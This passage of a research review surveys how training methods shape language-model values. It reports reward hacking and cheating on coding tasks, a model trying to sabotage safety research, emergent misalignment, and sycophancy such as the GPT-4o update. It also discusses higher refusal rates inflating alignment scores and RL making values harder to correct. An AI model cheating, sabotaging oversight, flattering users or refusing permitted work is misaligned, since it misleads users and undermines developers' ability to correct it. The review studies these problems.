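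Next, they limited the trait conversations to health. The resulting model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. Fourteen of the gains and one of the losses were significant. On impossible coding tasks, which test whether a model will cheat, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is still low but a large improvement for training on health conversations. A model trained on trait conversations without any health or science also gave better health advice, so the transfer worked in both directions. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the effect of the health data initially surprised them.

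A model could score well on such tests by refusing more often. The trained model refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The trained model might also have learned to recognise tests. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use, where this is less likely, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

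It is harder to judge how new the test situations were. Tests of deception and cheating look quite different from a conversation about medical evidence, but all three partly involve honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits lie behind many kinds of good behaviour. Their data give the hypothesis modest support. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.11, which is low but more than chance would produce.

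The researchers also tested whether the behaviour persisted when the models were told to play a careless medical adviser. Across five health evaluations, the standard model's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Instructions to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the trained model was not simply ignoring instructions.

### What the reward was based on

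OpenAI's result is evidence for RL, but not for learning from human comparisons, because the rewards came from written criteria. A person or a model had to decide beforehand what a good answer should contain. In this respect the method is closer to training on a written specification than to InstructGPT, whose labellers ranked answers.

In one control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model did not perform significantly better than the standard model on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits did on seven. Both models learned from their own answers through RL, so the difference must have come from the criteria for the reward. Human labellers who put helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's did, might therefore produce little carry-over to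 new situations. Labellers who compared answers for truthfulness or fairness might produce more, but the experiment did not test human judgements of either kind.

The main experiments did not include a model trained with SFT on the same conversations, so they cannot show that RL was necessary. The researchers could have tested this with rejection sampling, using the written criteria to select answers for SFT. This training might also carry over somewhat to new situations, since in *Teaching Claude Why*, SFT on advice about users' dilemmas improved how the model behaved when it faced temptations itself.

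Most people would also endorse these traits, so a model that becomes more truthful after health training has not necessarily learned to handle questions on which people's values differ, such as whether to admit fewer immigrants.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to repeat the main results with open models and their own data, because OpenAI had not released the details of its training data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, for about 51,000 answers over the whole run. This improved the traits in domains left out of training, raised scores on alignment benchmarks and made the model more resistant to harmful role-play instructions.

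The results were much weaker for two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these models much, or that newer models have less room to improve. If the data was the problem, developers can write better scenarios, but the method's success depends heavily on their doing so. If the models had little left to learn, trait training may add less as ordinary training improves.

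### One value at a time

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* directly compares how two training methods affect values, although its preference method is DPO, not RL. The researchers took 66 values from Claude's constitution, including honest feedback on creative work, respect for users' choices and a preference for reversible actions. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how the others changed.

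For DPO, the researchers searched six public datasets for comparisons in which one answer clearly fitted a value better than the other. They found enough for 49 of the values, with 4,000 comparisons each. For SFT, a Qwen model wrote 5,000 example answers for each value. The researchers trained four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. An AI judge scored how far each response favoured a given value.

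Let *a* be a model's average score for a value before training and *a*′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The effect of the training on that value is:

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for honest feedback, and researchers then train it to respect users' choices. If its score for honest feedback rises to 0.8, *G* is 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. If the score falls to 0.3, *G* is −0.5, because the model lost half of its original score.

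For the value being trained, *G* averaged 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method, so training typically closed between a quarter and two-fifths of the remaining gap. The side effects on other values were smaller but considerable. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the target value and 0.18, up or down, on other values. In the worst case, training the model on one value lowered its score on another by 79%. Training a model on one value is therefore likely to change many others.

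To see whether the two methods had the same side effects, the researchers made a grid of these effects for each model and method, with a row for each trained value and a column for each tested value. They then measured the correlation between the grids, leaving out each value's effect on itself. A correlation of 1 would mean that two grids ranked all the side effects in the same order.

| Grids compared | Correlation |
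|---|---|
| DPO on two different models | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| SFT on two different models | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| DPO and SFT on the same model | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| DPO and SFT on different models | 0.58 to 0.68 |

The training method and its data affected the pattern of side effects much more than the choice of model did. When trained with DPO, the smallest Olmo model had almost the same pattern as a Qwen model four times its size, with a similarity of 0.92. Its similarity to the SFT version of the same Olmo model was only 0.65. The researchers emphasise the average similarity of 0.76 across all the grids, but the difference between the methods is just as notable.

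The gap may come from differences in the data and starting models rather than the objective. DPO used answers from existing datasets, while SFT used new ones written by a single model. DPO also started from models already trained with SFT on neutral examples, whereas the value-specific SFT started from base models. Teaching a base model to hold a conversation probably changes many values in the same way, whichever value the examples illustrate. A fairer comparison would start both methods from the same neutral model and run SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO pairs.

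The Qwen model that wrote all the SFT answers may also have passed on some of its own habits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, mention one way this can happen, called subliminal learning. It can pass on even unrelated traits, but only between models that started from the same parameters. Subliminal learning probably does not explain the SFT grids, because the Olmo models showed nearly the same pattern as the Qwen ones. More ordinary habits, such as a cautious tone, could still have spread to both families.

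### Can developers predict the side effects?

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* tested whether values with similar descriptions rise and fall together, using a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were. Similarity had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual side effects, so the descriptions were almost useless for predicting them.

Measures based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, worked much better. For one of them, the researchers averaged the activations for answers that fitted a value, did the same for answers that went against it, and used the difference between the two averages as the model's representation of that value. They then compared these representations across values. The best measures of this type had a correlation of 0.45 with the side effects. The maximum possible for any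 measure that treats the effect of value A on value B as equal to the effect of B on A was about 0.89, so much of the pattern remains unexplained.

This is a problem for anyone writing a constitution or model spec, because two clauses that read alike may have quite different effects in training. Good values can also have bad side effects. The researchers cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became more sycophantic and more prone to errors.

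Similarity between the values' activations also helped predict how well the values held up under pressure. The researchers used DPO to train a Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. Models trained on values with similar activations were more likely to return to their values (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions did not reliably predict this. A set of values with similar activations may therefore carry over to new situations better than a collection of individually sensible rules, though the sets tested were random and much smaller than a real constitution.

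### How bad behaviour spreads

Training a model with SFT on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can do a great deal of harm to its behaviour elsewhere, which shows that SFT does more than memorise its examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and said that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

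Jagadeesh and colleagues found a similar effect when they used SFT to train a model on bad medical advice, and the bad conduct spread well beyond the examples. The model's score fell by 0.35 on a medical benchmark. It also fell on two tests unrelated to health, by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.46 on a set of alignment questions.

RL can do the same when it rewards cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then used RL on real coding tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

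This is hard to attribute to RL alone, because the documents may have taught the model to associate cheating with a certain kind of AI. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes, as its title indicates, a case where RL without such documents produced cheating but not the more extreme misconduct. Rewarding a bad act may therefore be less dangerous when nothing else in the training connects it with a bad character.

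One of the remedies, inoculation prompting, supports this idea. Developers tell the model during training that it should misbehave, then leave out the instruction when people use the model. This makes the misbehaviour less likely to appear later, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it also limited the broader misconduct that cheating had caused. The cheating may be the same with or without the instruction, but a model that cheats without permission is more likely to be dishonest than one that cheats when told to, which could simply be obedient. As in the earlier calculation about the fair-minded and the timid adviser, the context changes which character the behaviour suggests.

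Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether their trait training protects a model against harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the trait-trained model on the same bad medical advice as the other model. Its score on the main medical benchmark fell by 0.31, almost as much as the other model's, but it fell by only 0.08 on the general test of misalignment and 0.07 on the alignment questions. The comparison is not fair because the other model had not been through any RL, so the protection could have come from large amounts of RL in general rather than from the traits.

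They suggest that a few steps of SFT may bring out a character only shallowly, while RL can entrench it more deeply. If so, RL would help good values last, but it would also make it harder for developers to correct a value that turned out to be mistaken or out of date.

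## What training for average approval does to a model's values

OpenAI's trait training rewarded answers for meeting written criteria. In ordinary RLHF, the reward predicts how much annotators would like an answer on average. Averaging can erase minority views, and people sometimes like an answer because it flatters or agrees with them. SFT avoids some of these problems but can inherit them from its examples.

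### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to a question about immigration and 40% prefer answer B. If developers collect every annotator's preferred answer and run SFT on all of them, the average loss is lowest when the model matches the annotators' split, giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

A reward model turns the same votes into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At the optimum, RLHF multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/β). If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers, which also covers DPO. If a share *p* of people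 prefers an answer *y*, its probability at the optimum is:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

They note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. The table shows how often the model would give the majority's answer if it started from a reference model that gave each answer equally often.

| People who prefer A | SFT on everyone's answers | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 0.1 | RLHF, β = 0.01 |
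|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 98% | Practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Practically 100% |

Even β = 1 preserves the split only if the reference model favors neither answer. Suppose SFT has already taught it to give A 60% of the time. RLHF then multiplies A's odds of 1.5 by another 1.5, which raises A to 69% and in effect counts the majority's preference twice. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In extreme cases, which they call preference collapse, minority preferences have almost no effect on the model. The collapse is complete when there is no penalty for straying from the reference model, because the best policy is then always to give the answer with the highest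 reward, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which training may never reach. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, PPO hardly moved some models' stance on immigration even when every comparison favoured one side. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

SFT also loses the split if developers keep only one answer per prompt and choose it by majority vote, because B then never appears in the training data. Picking one annotator's answer at random preserves the split better, since B is still the answer to about 40% of similar prompts. Rejection sampling is closer to a majority vote. If the reward model scores A slightly higher and the model gives both answers equally often, A is selected from 94% of batches of four, and SFT then trains the model to reproduce that proportion.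 Developers can also lose the split after training if they lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If A and B differ in a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises A's share from 60% to 69%, and a temperature of zero produces A every time.

Preserving a split in opinion isn't always right. Slocum and colleagues put the rate of disagreement between raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data at 37%, but they think much of this may be random error. If so, favouring the majority filters out mistakes. A model that reproduces a 60/40 split also tells some users that immigration should rise and others that it should fall, without telling either group about the other answer. A model that always sets out both positions gives every user both views, even though its answers don't vary. Loss of variety is therefore most worrying when the one remaining answer takes a side.

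### Whose opinions models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to compare the probabilities that nine models gave to the options with the answers of Americans in 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means the two distributions match exactly, and a near miss, such as "a fair amount" instead of "a great deal", lowers the score less than a distant one. Every group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were.

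The next table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, a later model trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Tuning moved the model further from all four groups, but least from liberals and people with high incomes. It matched nobody well partly because it typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although even Democrats were more divided. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the model had converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates and lost the range of opinion within those groups.

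This comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. OpenAI's tuned models had been through different kinds of supervised and reinforcement learning, and an earlier one, text-davinci-001, was about as far from liberals and high earners. The tuned models best matched groups that resemble InstructGPT's labellers, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Those labellers both wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, so either method could have passed on their views. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI has not published who labelled the data for its commercial models.

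All nine models are long out of date. The multiple-choice format also matters, because the models rarely declined to choose an option, whereas a chatbot answering in its own words can set out both sides.

### Less variety, but of what kind?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the training method better. The researchers trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using either SFT alone or SFT followed by RLHF with β at 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT version's. They were also better, even when the models summarised news articles instead.

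A third measure, which counts how often answers contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. This measure comes closest to detecting differences of opinion, though summaries of the same post are unlikely to contradict each other anyway. Early tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful loss of variety, but the researchers suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

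When Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues strengthened the penalty, variety fell further, although in theory a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model. The formula for the optimum therefore can't fully explain the loss of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. So SFT can change a model's variety before preference training begins.

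### What people prefer and what models offer

PRISM, the dataset from which Bhatia and colleagues drew their questions, shows how much people's preferences differ. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Many of the conversations were about the participants' values or a controversial subject. In the first round, each person rated answers from up to four models. In the American sample, even the best single choice was the favourite only 45% of the time when it was among the options. Chance would give 25% with four models, so people do share some preferences, but more than half the time they preferred a different model.

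The ranking also depended on who did the rating. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. PRISM then simulated letting small panels choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the whole sample at least as well as those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this. These rankings mix values with other qualities, since refusals lowered a model's ratings and longer answers raised them.

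Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied values more directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday requests to a chatbot. For a message such as "I'm struggling with a loss", one reply might appeal to the user's faith and another offer secular comfort. Participants could also choose a balanced reply or a Llama model's default one. The replies differed along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression.

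People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but the 21 models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants fell in that range. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

Annotators who want a reply that mentions faith can't choose one if all four options are secular, so their votes record a preference about something else, such as length. This lack of variety may also explain the small value gaps that Bhatia and colleagues found in standard datasets.

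Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of training answers matters. They had a GPT-4o judge pick whichever answer to a PRISM prompt better fitted one of the four values, then trained Llama models towards that value by SFT, DPO or GRPO. With answers sampled in the usual way, all three methods changed the models little, even when the answers came from 21 different models. They then had a single model write four answers at once that represented diverse values. After training on these, the models beat their original versions in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the absolute figures are probably inflated, but the contrast between the two sets of answers probably isn't.

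In this experiment, the source of the answers mattered far more than whether the method was SFT or preference training. The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions differ instead of relying on one person's judgment.

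### Ways of keeping minority views

Better data gives a model more views to learn from, but standard RLHF would still favour the majority, so researchers have also tried changing the objective. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for keeping probability spread over many answers, weighted so that the optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences. A reward gap of 0.405 between two answers then gives a 60/40 split, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. They had to restrict the bonus to answers that resemble natural language. In tests on two small models, the new objective reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% and 41%. These results don't show that the trained models represented real minorities better.

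Slocum and colleagues keep the link to the reference model but separate it from the control of variety. The ordinary penalty does two jobs at once, since it holds the model near the reference and also keeps its answers spread out. They give the second job its own weight, α, and the optimum becomes:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p^{1/\alpha}$$

When α equals β, the method is standard RLHF. When α is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the trained model reproduces the 60/40 split. But answers got worse at high values of α, and the method performed best at intermediate values. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, for example, the model would still give the majority's answer 88% of the time.

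The new method did increase variety, though. When asked for a short story about a doctor, a Mistral model trained with DPO kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. The new method varied both, and it damaged the text less than raising the temperature, which filled some stories with gibberish.

Rewarding novelty is another option. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 16.7% more diverse outputs than standard RLHF for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and 6.2% more for one with 7 billion. On some measures of word choice, the version rewarded for novelty was more varied than the SFT model. But a model can express the same opinion in many ways, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it represents minority views.

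Chakraborty and colleagues, whose 2024 work Xiao and colleagues discuss, argue that a single reward function cannot represent people with conflicting preferences. They propose MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose the 60% give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the 40% do the reverse, and both groups give a compromise answer 0.55. Training on the average reward favours A, which averages 0.6, over the compromise, which averages 0.55. Training for the worst-off group favours the compromise, because the minority gives A a reward of 0.

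This requires comparing rewards between groups, which the votes alone don't allow. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards would fit its votes equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. Developers have to choose a common scale, and that choice is a judgement about fairness.

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so it can distinguish an answer that everybody finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate. Someone still has to decide which of the two the chatbot should give. No reward helps a group whose preferred answer never appears among the options, as the experiment with the PRISM prompts showed.

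### Why raters reward agreement

Annotators can agree and still reward the wrong thing. Sycophancy is the best-studied example. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons for this finding. A rater may find agreement supportive and polite even if she doesn't share the user's belief, or she may hold the same mistaken belief and count a correction as an error.

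They then show how a slight bias of this kind can grow. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the SFT model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The reward model learns a gap of only 0.2 between the two answers, but at β = 0.1 this multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. At β = 0.05 it agrees 93% of the time. But a model that agreed only 0.1% of the time before this training would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 0.1.

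This effect depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, taken over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, so a majority of votes for agreement isn't enough to produce it. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in 90% of these pairs and only 1% of the time in the rest, they choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds is about −0.1, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. A few cases in which almost everyone rejects agreement, perhaps because it would be dangerous, can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for it.

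Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The correcting answers received the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30 to 40%.

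These scores also predicted behaviour. The researchers had an SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Overall, a version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT version.

The tests used questions with a correct answer. On immigration there is no error to correct, so a rater who enjoys agreement has less reason to reject a response that agrees with them. Balanced data doesn't solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue. A model trained this way might support more immigration when talking to one user and less when talking to the next. Its answers would look even-handed or diverse when averaged over all users. A survey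 of the model's opinions that included nothing about the user would miss the problem.

### Does SFT escape?

SFT copies whatever agreement its examples contain, without a reward to exaggerate it. SFT on the winning answers from the comparisons above would make the model agree with the false belief 55% of the time, whatever its initial rate of agreement. RLHF on the same comparisons would raise agreement from 20% to only 23% with very light optimisation (β = 1), which is safer than SFT, but to 65% with strong optimisation (β = 0.1), which is worse.

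Rejection sampling can produce more sycophancy than either method, although its last step is SFT. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and the rest correct it, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer above every correcting one. A batch of 16 answers then contains at least one agreeing answer 97% of the time, so training on the highest-scoring answer from each batch teaches the model to agree 97% of the time. SFT on answers from an existing chatbot may also copy sycophancy that the chatbot learned from its own preference training.

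SFT can reduce sycophancy if the examples are right. Irpan and colleagues train a model to give the same answer when the user expresses an opinion as it gives when the user expresses none, so no human has to judge which belief is true. In principle, this also works for contested questions, since a model's position on immigration shouldn't depend on the user's. But the method preserves whatever position the model started with.

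Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the RLHF reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. In the example above, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the gap that the raters' bias created, and the model still agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. They haven't tested this version in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then selecting the best of several answers.

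The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by choosing which facts to mention. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false. They could apply a similar penalty to contested opinions, but a model that avoids agreeing with anyone would also be flawed.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions in ways OpenAI had not intended. The company mentioned risks to mental health and the risk of emotional reliance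 on the model.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The company uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. It said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time, and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Someone told that quitting their job tomorrow is a brave idea may press thumbs-up at once and regret it a month later, but the rating doesn't change.

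SFT on good examples did not prevent this. OpenAI's usual process begins with SFT on a broad set of ideal responses written by people, according to the company's description, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Later training on rewards can evidently override the effects of SFT.

Another weakness of thumbs-up ratings is that the rater also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse, since raters are especially likely to share the misconceptions in their own prompts. They suggest having someone else judge the answers. The GPT-4o episode can't confirm this conjecture, because OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Researchers could test it by having both the people who wrote a set of prompts and independent raters judge the same answers, then training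 a reward model on each set of ratings. An independent rater might still reward politeness, but would have less reason to defend the user's mistake.

### When the reward stops being a good guide

A reward model can score honest answers higher on average and still produce a dishonest model if training optimises for its scores too strongly. This is called over-optimisation. The reward keeps rising, but beyond some point the answers get worse, because the model learns to give answers that the reward model scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in models trained to write summaries.

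Shapira and colleagues explain how it can happen with sycophancy. A few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the result under strong optimisation, even if most agreeing answers score badly. Suppose a model initially corrects a false belief half of the time, and every correction earns a reward of 1. Of its agreeing answers, 95% earn 0, but the other 5% are so charming that the reward model mistakenly gives them 3. The formula for the optimum then gives these results:

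| Strength of the penalty | Average reward | Answers that correct the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 50% |
| β = 10 | 0.62 | 52% |
| β = 1 | 1.23 | 58% |
| β = 0.5 | 2.38 | 26% |
| β = 0.25 | 2.99 | 1% |

Light training makes the model more honest, but stronger training makes it almost completely sycophantic. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the last model was the best.

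SFT on a fixed set of answers doesn't train a model to find the reward model's mistakes. If 5% of the demonstrations were charming but wrong, a perfectly trained model would give such answers about 5% of the time. But the problem returns if developers use the reward model to pick each example from a very large batch.

### Is the feedback to blame?

Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that these faults lie in the feedback. Shapira and colleagues largely support this view of sycophancy. In their analysis, optimisation amplifies an existing bias, and the same procedure made models more truthful on prompts where the reward favoured correction. They therefore argue for basing rewards on explicit rules or on oversight by other models. OpenAI's trait training is also consistent with the defenders' reply, since its benefits depended on the reward criteria.

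However, changing who gives the feedback may not be enough. An AI judge trained on human preferences could also have learned to reward agreement. Any reward model makes some mistakes, and how much harm those mistakes do depends partly on how strongly developers optimise against it.

The reply works least well for averaging. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% sincerely prefer B, the minority's votes are not a bias to correct, and more careful annotators would only measure the split more precisely. Xiao and colleagues show that standard RLHF can suppress such a minority even with a perfect reward model. To preserve the split, developers have to choose a different objective, use a much stronger penalty, or teach the model to present both views in the same answer.
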